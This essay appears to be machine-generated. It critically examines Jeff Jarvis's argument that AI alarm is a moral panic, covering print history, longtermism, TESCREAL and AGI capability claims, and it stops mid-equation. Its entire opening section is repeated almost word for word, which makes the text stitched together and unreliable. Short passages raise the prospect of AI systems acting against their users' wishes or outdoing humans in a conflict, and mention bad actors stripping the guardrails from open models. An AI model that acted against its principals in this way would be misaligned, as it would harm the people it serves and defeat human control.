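# Jeff Jarvis's case against AI moral panic and doomerism

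## Jarvis and his argument from the history of print and moral panic

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist and journalism professor who argues that the present fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is a moral panic, meaning that public alarm about a supposed threat to society is out of proportion to the evidence of harm. He based this argument on the history of the printing press. It underlies two further claims he makes, that predictions of AI wiping out humanity serve the people who build it and that AI systems should be free to learn from published work.

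Jarvis worked for newspapers in Chicago and San Francisco before he moved to magazines. He told Sean Plottner in *The Whistleblower* that he came up with the idea for Entertainment Weekly, which launched in 1990, while he was People's television critic. He later ran the online arm of the publisher Advance and has written the blog BuzzMachine since 2001. Jarvis (2023) recalled in a farewell post that he was the first professor at the City University of New York's (CUNY) new journalism school in 2005. He is now emeritus there. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) also lists him as a visiting professor at Stony Brook's School of Communication and Journalism and a distinguished fellow at Montclair State's Center for Cooperative Media. He co-hosts two podcasts about AI, Intelligent Machines and AI Inside.

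### The Gutenberg parenthesis

The Gutenberg parenthesis is the thesis that the age of print was an interval between two eras of more fluid, conversational communication. Three scholars at the University of Southern Denmark, Lars Ole Sauerberg, Thomas Pettitt and Marianne Børch, developed it before Jarvis took it up. *Gutenberg Parenthesis* (Armour, 2026) traces the term to Sauerberg in 2007.

Pettitt, a medievalist, explained the idea to the journalist Dean Starkman using the tales of King Arthur. A medieval storyteller learned a tale from another teller, had no fixed text to follow, and changed it to suit the audience. Books later fixed the words, and readers came to trust the book as a form. Online, people again rework what they receive. Sauerberg gave the example of fan fiction, putting the number of amateur additions to the Harry Potter story at more than 600,000. Pettitt preferred to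 call this return a "restoration", like that of the English monarchy after the Civil War, in which something old comes back into a changed world.

Neither Sauerberg nor Pettitt argued for optimism. Starkman objected that medieval society was deeply hierarchical, while internet enthusiasts promise to flatten hierarchy. Sauerberg replied that what returns is the *problem* of authority, the need to work out whom to believe. Asked whether the loss of print's institutions might bring back the Dark Ages, Pettitt said "quite possibly". He also declined to say that media cause social change, but thought the two have so far moved together.

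The optimism is Jarvis's addition. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) he broadly accepts the Danish thesis and asks what society's entry into the age of print can teach it about leaving. Much depends on how slowly print developed. Jarvis ran through the dates in late 2023 on the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos:

- **1450–1454:** Gutenberg prints his Bible. For the next fifty years printers mostly imitate scribes.
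- **About 1500:** Books acquire page numbers, title pages and paragraph indents.
- **About 1600:** The essay, the modern novel, the newspaper and a market for printed plays all appear within a few years of one another.
- **The 1800s:** Steam presses, wood-pulp paper and typesetting machines arrive, the first real changes in the technology since Gutenberg, and with them the mass press.

Jarvis dates the internet from the commercial web browser, which he placed in 1994 in a 2023 interview with Publishers Weekly. By that count, the present is about 1480 "in Gutenberg years". He said on Radio Davos that delegates to a conference on the future of print in 1480 would have been looking at books that still seemed handwritten, with no idea what was coming. He concludes that it is too soon to know what the internet is or to think anyone can control it. When the host, Robin Pomeroy, suggested that the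 same goes for AI, Jarvis agreed and called the two "a continuum". He also cited a 1998 paper by James Dewar of the RAND research institute, which concluded that countries that tried to control the press fell behind.

Jarvis wants new institutions instead of control. His favourite example is Niccolò Perotti, a translator who was so annoyed by a bad edition of Pliny in 1470 that he asked the Pope to appoint someone to check texts before printing. Historians call this the first demand for press censorship, but Jarvis reads it as a demand for editors and publishers, which society eventually invented.

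Reviewers liked the book's history better than the lessons Jarvis drew from it. John Naughton (2023), technology columnist of the Observer, called it the best general account of print technology he had seen, but thought Jarvis lost his way once he reached the end of the print era. The literary scholar Pritha Mukherjee, writing for the book-history society SHARP (2024), endorsed the call to fund institutions that foster public understanding, but found it impractical to expect governments and large technology companies to build them together, given how the companies have behaved for thirty years. The Morning Star's reviewer complained that Jarvis ignores China's much earlier movable type. Jarvis did say, at least on Radio Davos, that Korea and China printed first and that his subject was the broad spread of printing after Gutenberg.

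Naughton agrees that nobody could have known what print would do. He imagines a pollster in Mainz in 1485 asking passers-by whether the new invention will undermine the Church, set off religious wars and encourage science. But this ignorance weakens the case for reassurance as much as the case for alarm, because the wars were among the things nobody foresaw. Jarvis said of the people who faced the first presses, "Some weren't as terrified as they should have been", referring to the Catholic Church. He also acknowledges that the Thirty Years' War and the peasants' wars came before society "figured out" print. Someone in 1480 who knew these wars were coming might have wanted more precaution, or at least might not have found much comfort in the eventual benefits.

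Jarvis told Pomeroy that his argument is probably "most vulnerable" on the question of speed, since people keep telling him that change now comes much faster. He replies that change is slow and has barely begun. He finds that frightening, because nobody knows how far it will go, and comforting, because "it means we have time".

His own dates make this hard to accept for AI. The press hardly changed for three and a half centuries after Gutenberg, so Montaigne and Cervantes, like the censors and lawyers, could be inventive with a stable technology. AI developers replace their systems with markedly more capable ones every year. Even if people adapt to new media no faster than they did in 1500, AI will keep changing as they do. The analogy gives a reason to expect surprises, but I can find nothing in it that establishes how much time people will have to deal with them.

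## Jarvis and his argument from the history of print and moral panic

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist and journalism professor who argues that the current fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is a moral panic, meaning public alarm about a supposed threat to society that is out of proportion to the evidence of harm. He built this argument on the history of the printing press, and it underlies two of his other claims: that predictions that AI will wipe out humanity serve the people who build it, and that AI systems should be free to learn from published work.

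Jarvis worked for newspapers in Chicago and San Francisco before he moved to magazines. He told Sean Plottner in *The Whistleblower* that he came up with the idea for *Entertainment Weekly*, which launched in 1990, while he was television critic at *People*. He later ran the online arm of the publisher Advance, and he has written the blog BuzzMachine since 2001. In a farewell post, Jarvis (2023) recalled being the first professor at the new journalism school of the City University of New York (CUNY) in 2005. He is now emeritus there. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) also lists him as a visiting professor at Stony Brook's School of Communication and Journalism and a distinguished fellow at Montclair State's Center for Cooperative Media. He co-hosts two podcasts about AI, Intelligent Machines and AI Inside.

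### The Gutenberg parenthesis

The Gutenberg parenthesis is the thesis that the age of print was an interval between two eras of more fluid, conversational communication. Lars Ole Sauerberg, Thomas Pettitt and Marianne Børch, all at the University of Southern Denmark, developed it before Jarvis took it up. Armour (2026), in *Gutenberg Parenthesis*, traces the term to Sauerberg in 2007.

Pettitt, a medievalist, explained the idea to the journalist Dean Starkman with the tales of King Arthur. Medieval storytellers learned the tales from one another, had no fixed text to follow, and changed them to suit the audience. Books then fixed the words, and readers came to trust the book form itself. Online, people again rework what they receive. Sauerberg's example was fan fiction, and he put the number of amateur additions to the Harry Potter story at more than 600,000. Pettitt preferred to call this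 change a "restoration" because, like the English monarchy after the Civil War, the old practice has returned to a changed world.

Neither Sauerberg nor Pettitt argued for optimism. Starkman objected that medieval society was very hierarchical, while internet enthusiasts promise to flatten hierarchy. Sauerberg replied that the *problem* of authority returns, meaning that people must again work out whom to believe. When Starkman asked whether losing print's institutions might bring back the Dark Ages, Pettitt said "quite possibly". Pettitt also declined to say that media cause social change, though he thought the two had so far moved together.

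The optimism is Jarvis's addition. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) he broadly accepts the Danish thesis and asks what society's entry into the age of print can teach it about leaving. Much depends on how slowly print developed. Jarvis ran through the dates in late 2023 on the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos:

- 1450 to 1454: Gutenberg prints his Bible. For the next fifty years printers mostly imitate scribes.
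- About 1500: books acquire page numbers, title pages and paragraph indents.
- About 1600: the essay, the modern novel, the newspaper and a market for printed plays appear.
- The 1800s: steam presses, wood-pulp paper and typesetting machines arrive. Jarvis counts these as the first innovations in the technology itself since Gutenberg, and they lead to the mass press.

Jarvis counts the internet's age from the commercial web browser, which he dated to 1994 in Publishers Weekly's *Jeff Jarvis on the Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023). That puts the present at about 1480 "in Gutenberg years". He said on Radio Davos that delegates to a conference on the future of print in 1480 would have been looking at books that still seemed handwritten, with no idea of what was coming. He concludes that it is too soon to know what the internet is or to think anyone can control it. When the host, Robin Pomeroy,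 suggested that the same goes for AI, Jarvis agreed and called the two "a continuum". He also cited a 1998 paper by James Dewar of the RAND research institute, which concluded that countries that tried to control the press fell behind.

Jarvis wants new institutions instead of control. He likes the story of Niccolò Perotti, a translator who was so offended by a shoddy edition of Pliny in 1470 that he asked the Pope to appoint someone to check texts before printing. Jarvis reads this request, traditionally considered the first call for press censorship, as a call for editors and publishers, which society eventually invented.

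Reviewers liked the history better than the lessons Jarvis drew from it. John Naughton, reviewing *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), called it the best general account of print technology he had seen, but thought Jarvis lost his way once he reached the end of the print era. In SHARP's review (2024), the humanities researcher Pritha Mukherjee endorsed the call to fund institutions that foster public understanding, but found it impractical to expect governments and large technology companies to work together on this, given what has motivated the companies for thirty years. The Morning Star's reviewer complained that Jarvis ignores China's much earlier movable type. On Radio Davos, at least, he said that Korea and China printed first and that his subject was the broad spread of printing after Gutenberg.

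Naughton accepts the point about ignorance and illustrates it by imagining a pollster in Gutenberg's city in 1485 who asks passers-by whether the new invention will undermine the Church, set off religious wars and encourage science. Nobody could have known. But this weakens the case for reassurance as much as the case for alarm, because the wars were among the things nobody foresaw. Jarvis openly acknowledges the danger. "Some weren't as terrified as they should have been", he remarked of the first people to face the press, referring to the Catholic Church. He grants that the Thirty Years' War and the peasant wars came before society "figured out" print. Someone in 1480 who could have foreseen those wars might well have wanted more precaution.

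Jarvis told Pomeroy that his argument is probably "most vulnerable" on speed, since people keep telling him that change now comes much faster. He replies that change is in fact slow and has barely begun. He finds that frightening, because nobody knows how far it will go, but also comforting, because "it means we have time".

His own dates make this hard to accept for AI. On his account, the press itself hardly changed for three and a half centuries, so inventive writers like Montaigne and Cervantes, as well as the censors, were working with a stable technology. AI developers replace their systems with markedly more capable ones every year. People may adapt to new media no faster than they did in 1500, and AI will keep changing while they do. The analogy is a good reason to expect surprises, but it does not establish how long anyone will have to deal with them.

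### Moral panic and *The Web We Weave*

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, an early 1970s study of the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups. In the sequence Cohen described, a condition, an event or a group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, and the mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions against it, recognised experts offer diagnoses and cures, and people settle on some way of coping. The condition then disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and more visible. So a society can go through this sequence over a real problem, and anyone who uses the phrase to mean an excessive reaction has to show separately that the reaction was excessive.

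Jarvis adds a motive to Cohen's sequence. In *The Web We Weave* (2024) he defends the internet against the charges that it divides people, makes them stupid and addicts their children. Together with his interviews, the book yields an argument in four steps:

1. A new medium lets people speak in public whom the old media had left out. Jarvis's example from the internet is Black Lives Matter, which he compares, with some hesitation, to the Reformation.
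2. The people who used to control public speech lose standing and resent it. In Plutopia's *Jeff Jarvis* he describes them as "old white men who look like me".
3. They raise an alarm. As he put it in Revolution.Social's *Jeff Jarvis on the Death of Mass Media*, they try to fight the new speech and control it, and then "launch into a moral panic about it".
4. Lawmakers act on the alarm before anyone has proved that the medium causes the harm, and the resulting laws restrict everybody's speech.

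His cases include novels, which critics expected to ruin women's morals, and nickelodeons, the early cinemas that the Chicago Tribune denounced in its editorials. He also cites film, the telegraph, radio, television, video games and rock lyrics. The 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, about a Martian invasion, fits the third step well. The New York Times reported mass hysteria, but A. Brad Schwartz read hundreds of listeners' letters and, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, found that few had believed in the attack. Freethink's *"War of the Worlds" didn't panic America. Newspapers did* attributes much of the reported hysteria to newspapers that feared losing advertising.

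In *The Web We Weave*, Jarvis gives AI its own chapter, directly after the one on moral panics. He treats it as another tool, "like the printing press and steam, the transmitter and the automobile", that people can use for good or bad ends. Bonnie Kristian quotes the line in her review for Christianity Today, *The Internet's Sins Are Our Sins. But It Shouldn't Escape All Blame* (2024). On her reading, Jarvis sees generative AI as a sort of detector of society's sins, since it learns from what people have written. He would let students spend less time on memorising and on "content creation", because machines can now do both. He has no affection for the developers, whom he calls "AI boys", and he wants to take the technology away from them once they have launched it.

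The first step requires AI to give people a voice. Jarvis said on Radio Davos that it could do this by helping the many people who find writing intimidating. He added that his own students had objected that a machine writing for people may erase their dialect and make them sound like those who always had the means to write. He said he did not know how that would turn out.

The book's remedy is the "covenant". The idea seems to have been central from the start, since IAPP's author profile, *Jeff Jarvis*, gives the planned title as *The Internet We Deserve: Covenants for a Connected World*. A covenant in Jarvis's sense is an open-ended statement of what users, companies, technologists, governments and researchers owe one another, which they write together and revise as circumstances change. It is meant to be voluntary, though Jarvis suggests that government could begin by expecting companies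 to negotiate covenants in public, and that legislators might impose rules on companies that refuse.

Kristian, a self-described tech sceptic, agreed that people are responsible for what they do online, that law is a poor way to change manners, and that panic makes bad legislation. But she did not accept the covenants, because she argued that an expectation from government is regulation backed by force and that a covenant needs a real relationship, which she does not have with Mark Zuckerberg. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer of *The Web We Weave* wrote more bluntly that, without a blueprint for creating covenants, the well-intentioned book "doesn't seem to have much of a point".

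The idea of the neutral tool drew a more damaging criticism. Kristian argues that a hammer also affects the hand that swings it, which grows calloused. Wendy Grossman made the point concrete in her review of *The Web We Weave*. She shares Jarvis's view of media history and lists his principles for regulation without complaint: transparency, accountability, disclosure, redress, and rules for behaviour rather than content. But he says little about design, and the same users behave differently depending on how a platform is built. AOL capped its chatrooms at 23 people, too few to start a revolution. The developers of the social network Mastodon left out the button for quoting another person's post because they believed it encouraged pile-ons.

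Jarvis had given a partial answer on the World Economic Forum's podcast before these reviews appeared, when he said the danger lies in what people may do with a technology, not in the technology itself. This assigns responsibility to people, but it doesn't refute Grossman's point, because designers are people too and what they build changes what everyone else is likely to do. The answer is weaker still for AI, because warnings about extinction mostly concern what AI systems might do against their users' wishes, which a theory of tools and their users doesn't cover.

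### From past panics to AI

Suppose Jarvis is right about every panic on his list. What follows for AI? Less than he needs. How far an alarm should move anyone towards believing in a danger depends on how often such alarms occur when the danger is real, compared with how often they occur when it is not:

$$\frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no danger} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{no danger})} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no danger})}$$

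If every new medium sets off an alarm, harmful or not, the last fraction equals one, and the alarm doesn't change the probability of danger. A long run of false alarms can also lower the starting odds that the next medium is harmful, but only if someone has also counted the true alarms, which a list of panics excludes by definition. For example, the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public, and nobody now calls his warning a moral panic. The United States did not begin removing the lead until the 1970s.

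Not every new technology sets off an alarm. In The New York Times in March 2026, Andrew Heisel reported on a review of more than 40,000 articles about the telephone, including every headline that mentioned it in one newspaper database during the telephone's first thirty years. Heisel found no evidence of panic, though the telephone changed a great deal and gave people plenty to dislike. Ellis Cashmore, however, counts the telephone among the great media panics in *Mediaphobia* and quotes the historian Michèle Martin on women who were forbidden to use it. Both could be right, since households can restrict women's calls without any outcry in the press.

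Heisel's finding weakens the general pattern Jarvis describes, though it does not show that he made an error. The list he gave Plutopia includes the telegraph but not the telephone. The telephone is also missing from the examples Grossman takes from his book and from those in Susan Ness's endorsement on the publisher's page. Jarvis could say that the telephone carried private talk, so no editor or bishop lost an audience to it. But the telegraph carried private messages too, and Ness's examples include electricity and bicycles, where it is hard to see whose control of public speech was threatened.

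Serious harms can also fail to cause a panic. In *Why Do Some Social Issues Fail to Detonate Moral Panics?* (2008), the historian Philip Jenkins examined child pornography on the internet, which did not start a media frenzy although it had every feature that normally starts one. He attributed this partly to the technical shortcomings of the police. The presence or absence of alarm is therefore a poor guide to how serious a harm is, and somebody has to examine the harm itself.

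Cassell and Cramer began their study of fears about girls online with crime statistics, before turning to how people had reacted to earlier communication technologies. The statistics showed that among single-offender crimes against girls, the share committed by adult strangers had fallen since 1994, as internet use was rising. Jarvis likewise disputes the claim that the internet traps people in "filter bubbles" of the like-minded by citing Axel Bruns's review of the research, which found little sign of them. Such evidence makes a much better argument than a list of old panics. This kind of argument is harder to make about extinction, for which there are no comparable statistics, so a critic has to address the reasons people give for expecting it.

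Those people also fit Jarvis's pattern badly. *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* includes a study of twentieth-century reactions to new media, which almost always centred on harm to children and teenagers. Worries about children and chatbots belong in that tradition, but fear of human extinction does not. The theory of resentful incumbents was meant to explain publishers and broadcasters who lose their audience to something new. Many of the people who warn that AI could end humanity study it or build it for a living, and its rise has improved their standing, so resentment does not explain their warnings. Jarvis explains them by their philosophy and their interests.

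## The 2023 attack on artificial general intelligence, doomers and longtermism

In 2023 several of the people who build AI warned that it might kill everyone. In March the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* accuses the prestige press of copying the tabloids' scare stories, citing a New York Times essay titled "If we don't master AI, it will master us".

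On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about AI, so a lot of observers read the dismissal as a fight over safety. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within a week.

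Jarvis (2023) wrote *Artificial general bullshit* in response to the crisis while it was still going on, just after he attended a World Economic Forum conference on governing AI. He was pleased that people there dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, almost as soon as it came up. He called Altman's claim to be building AGI "bullshit", and applied the same word to the board members' "cult of effective altruism and AI doomerism" and to everything ChatGPT writes. The word "doomer" usually means a person who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. But Jarvis also wrote that people should take AI's abilities seriously, "even with wonder", and he reported without complaint a discussion group's worry that AI would help people invent new diseases.

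### Hubris, guardrails and open models

Jarvis's case against AGI is mostly about the character of the people who pursue it. He wrote that these "boys" think they are so smart that they can build a machine smarter than everyone, themselves included, and so powerful that it could destroy humanity unless the rest of us listen to them. He relied on other guests for evidence that they are wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted Elon Musk to bet $100,000 on his own prediction that AGI will arrive by 2029. Another participant suspected that large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next piece of it, might turn out to be a parlour trick. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, came closest to an argument. He said he could not prove that AI won't wipe people out, but he also could not prove that radio waves won't attract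 aliens who would.

Ten years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had offered a different comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He argued that even an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Which comparison suits AI depends on whether anyone has a specific reason to expect trouble. There is at least one such reason, since several companies are openly trying to build machines that outperform people.

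Jarvis also thinks that talk of doom flatters the people doing the talking. A few months later, on ConnectSafely's podcast *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics* (2024), he said that developers announce they have made a tool powerful enough to destroy mankind, promise not to let it, and ask everyone to put them in charge. This fits Altman well enough, but not Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, who wants everyone to stop building. Jarvis himself told the host that Yudkowsky would shut AI down and that the investor Marc Andreessen would let nothing stand in its way, and he attributed both positions to "male ego and testosterone". If that motive can lead equally well to opposite demands, it does not explain much about either.

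The best claim in the post is about guardrails, the restrictions that developers build into a model, and most doomers would agree with it. Jarvis concluded that nobody can guarantee safety, because no designer can anticipate every use that a malicious person might invent, let alone every unintended consequence. He still wanted developers to try. Most doomers would also share his sympathy for a participant who disliked Altman's reported plan to work out how to make AGI, then how to make it safe, and only then what its benefits are.

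But Jarvis also argued for open models, which anyone can download, run and change. He said they would give the big companies some competition, bring the technology to researchers and countries that could not otherwise afford it, and let outsiders audit it. Others at the conference feared that bad actors would take an open model such as Meta's LLaMA and get round its guardrails. Jarvis referred them to his doubts about whether guardrails work at all. That reply is too quick, because an imperfect guardrail still stops some people, and a company that runs its own model can repair the guardrail or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. If AI might help someone to invent a disease, that is a serious risk, and Jarvis did not weigh it against the benefits of openness.

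His last complaint was that reporters keep quoting the men who make AI. He wrote that they should call Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four women co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of LLMs, known as *Stochastic Parrots*. He also wanted reporters to call Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the beliefs of AI's proponents. On the podcast he listed harms that such critics stress: fraud, bias, environmental damage, and the treatment of workers in poor countries.

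Jarvis's complaint had some merit. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023) describes how someone might read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, look for like-minded people on effective altruist forums, and find a job at OpenAI through a careers service from the same movement. A reporter who talks only to people on that path will hear one set of assumptions. But Jarvis's example of an overexposed AI maker was Hinton, a worried AI scholar who had been a university professor for most of his career and had left Google that spring.

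### TESCREAL and the origins of an idea

Jarvis told his readers to learn about TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and Gebru coined for seven overlapping movements or beliefs. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, gives the names. The essayist Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, explains them roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance with far longer lives or new senses.
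- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and become, or create, many new kinds of mind.
- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.
- Effective altruism: the movement with ties to OpenAI's board.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the long-run future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

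Gebru and Torres argue that the moral framework behind much of the pursuit of AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They think that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among the people who build AI, and that these people talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, so the historical link is real in at least one case. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

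Jarvis adopts mostly the critique's account of motives. On the podcast, he called these "somewhat loony philosophies" that are about power and money as much as anything. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (November 2026), he also takes up the link to eugenics.

I think this should count very little against the prediction that AI could kill everyone, because the prediction doesn't depend on its believers' good character. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, and nobody distrusts a correlation for that reason. The history of eugenics matters when someone proposes to decide which kinds of people should exist in the future, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can control a machine more capable than they are. A financial motive doesn't refute the prediction either. A man who sells fire alarms has every reason to exaggerate, so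 customers need to find out for themselves how often houses burn rather than take his word for it.

Brennan, responding to Torres and not Jarvis, objects that the label lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who push for delay are responsible for deaths. Brennan allows that the two share assumptions outsiders may miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future, but compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

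Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, can reply from experience, having belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, also defend the idea of a common core. They argue that doomers and boosters are two sides of one coin because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. It is fair to say that both expect autonomous and powerful AI, but the claim that both think its development is inevitable is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's campaign to stop it.

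### Bostrom's numbers

Longtermism is the part of the acronym that Jarvis attacks most, and he attacks it through a number. It comes from Bostrom's 2013 article on existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a hundred years, this gives

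$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{10^2 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16} \text{ lives.}$$

Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8 \text{ lives,}$$

or a hundred million, from a change in risk too small for anyone to measure.

Bostrom also gives a far larger estimate, in which most future minds run on computers spread through space. Jarvis's glossary reports it as 10⁵⁴ "future human beings", but Bostrom's figure is 10⁵⁴ *years* of experience, which he converts to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, so Jarvis's number is a hundred times too high. (On the podcast he said 10⁵⁸ human beings, which matches a count of lives in Bostrom's later *Superintelligence*.) The glossary's error hardly matters. More importantly, Bostrom's argument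 doesn't need computer minds. Jarvis can ridicule them as machines posing as humans, but the argument can still rest on the 10¹⁶ ordinary people on Earth.

Bostrom also seems to have made an arithmetic error. He gives the large estimate, 10⁵² lives, a 1 per cent chance of being right and supposes that the risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but multiplying his inputs gives 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰. The discrepancy is a factor of ten billion, yet it makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason to be uneasy about reasoning with such numbers.

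Jarvis worries, with some reason, that longtermist arguments make present suffering look trivial. Bostrom observes that the world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on a graph of world population. He adds that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. But that comparison depends on assumptions he states openly, chiefly that the value of lives adds up and that it does not matter when they occur. He also presents giving priority to existential risk as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. According to Brennan, philosophers in these circles generally regard arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be escaped.

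Jarvis calls *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, a textbook of longtermism. In the book, MacAskill makes the more modest claim that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. A stronger form of longtermism makes it the most important one. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes MacAskill's view that the future "could be very big" and "very good—or very bad". The reviewer objects that the good version calls for growth and technology even if that requires great sacrifices, so the modest definition has not reassured every critic. But that definition does not imply, as Jarvis's summary does, that only the far future matters.

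People can also worry about AI without accepting longtermism. About eight billion people are alive now. If extinction might come within decades, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of them, without counting future generations. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save only 80. The case for reducing a large, near risk therefore depends very little on the far future, while the case for reducing a minute one depends mostly on it.

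*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the same question for people who do not count the loss of future lives as a harm. It concludes that when estimates of the risk, or of how easily people can reduce it, differ by a factor of ten, most of the disagreement is about the facts. Brennan says the same of Torres and the longtermists. People who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and nobody has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan's claim that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it" is a little strong, since believing that human minds are not unique affects how likely AGI seems. But even if Jarvis refuted longtermism completely, he would still have to say how likely the danger is.

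### Whether AGI is "bullshit"

Jarvis answered in 2023 that the machines were not capable of it. He partly meant by "bullshit" that the term AGI is vague, and others have raised similar concerns. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has drifted since it spread beyond technical papers. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan expressed a related doubt in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), calling "superintelligence" a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one. Jarvis also meant that the developers could not do what they said, and that claim can be checked against what has happened since.

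METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported figures of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check, so the results do not show that AI can do most mental work.

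The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A system that can do this has substantial mathematical ability, whatever one calls it.

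Jarvis told Congress in January 2024 that LLMs only predict words, as a warning against using them where facts matter. He had earlier written in an essay for the German magazine Stern that they have no conception of truth. The claim about predicting words roughly describes the first stage of training. Developers then train the models further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a test, such as a program that runs. The model still produces text one piece at a time, but it now favours pieces that tend to lead to a rewarded answer over those most likely to come next in human writing. The word "only" also understates how much prediction can involve, since anyone who could reliably predict the next line of a correct proof could prove theorems.

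The Riemann proof also shows that a model's results can be true even if the model has no grasp of truth, since Lean rejects an invalid step no matter who or what wrote it. Jarvis's statement that the output is "all hallucinations" therefore doesn't make sense. His practical advice not to rely on unchecked output still does, because there is no such checker for most legal briefs or news stories.

In *Rethinking intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) praised a paper by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and three colleagues as the perfect expression of his complaints about "AGI, or BS for short". That paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that human intelligence is not general. It argues that evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks, and that they feel general because they cannot see what they are missing. Magnus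 Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

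They may well be right, but this helps Jarvis less than he thinks. He reads the paper as a rebuke to people who dream of surpassing human intelligence in every way, but its proposed goal is an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at *any* task they can do, and at useful tasks they can't. That is more ambitious than many definitions of AGI. If the best human player is bad at chess, people may be just as far from the best possible performance in planning, persuasion or hacking. To be dangerous, a machine would only have to be better than people at the tasks that matter in a conflict with them, even if it were not general in any deep sense.

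Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that LLMs are the way to get there, because their errors grow with the length of what they write. The argument, which LeCun has made in lectures, is that if each piece of text has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

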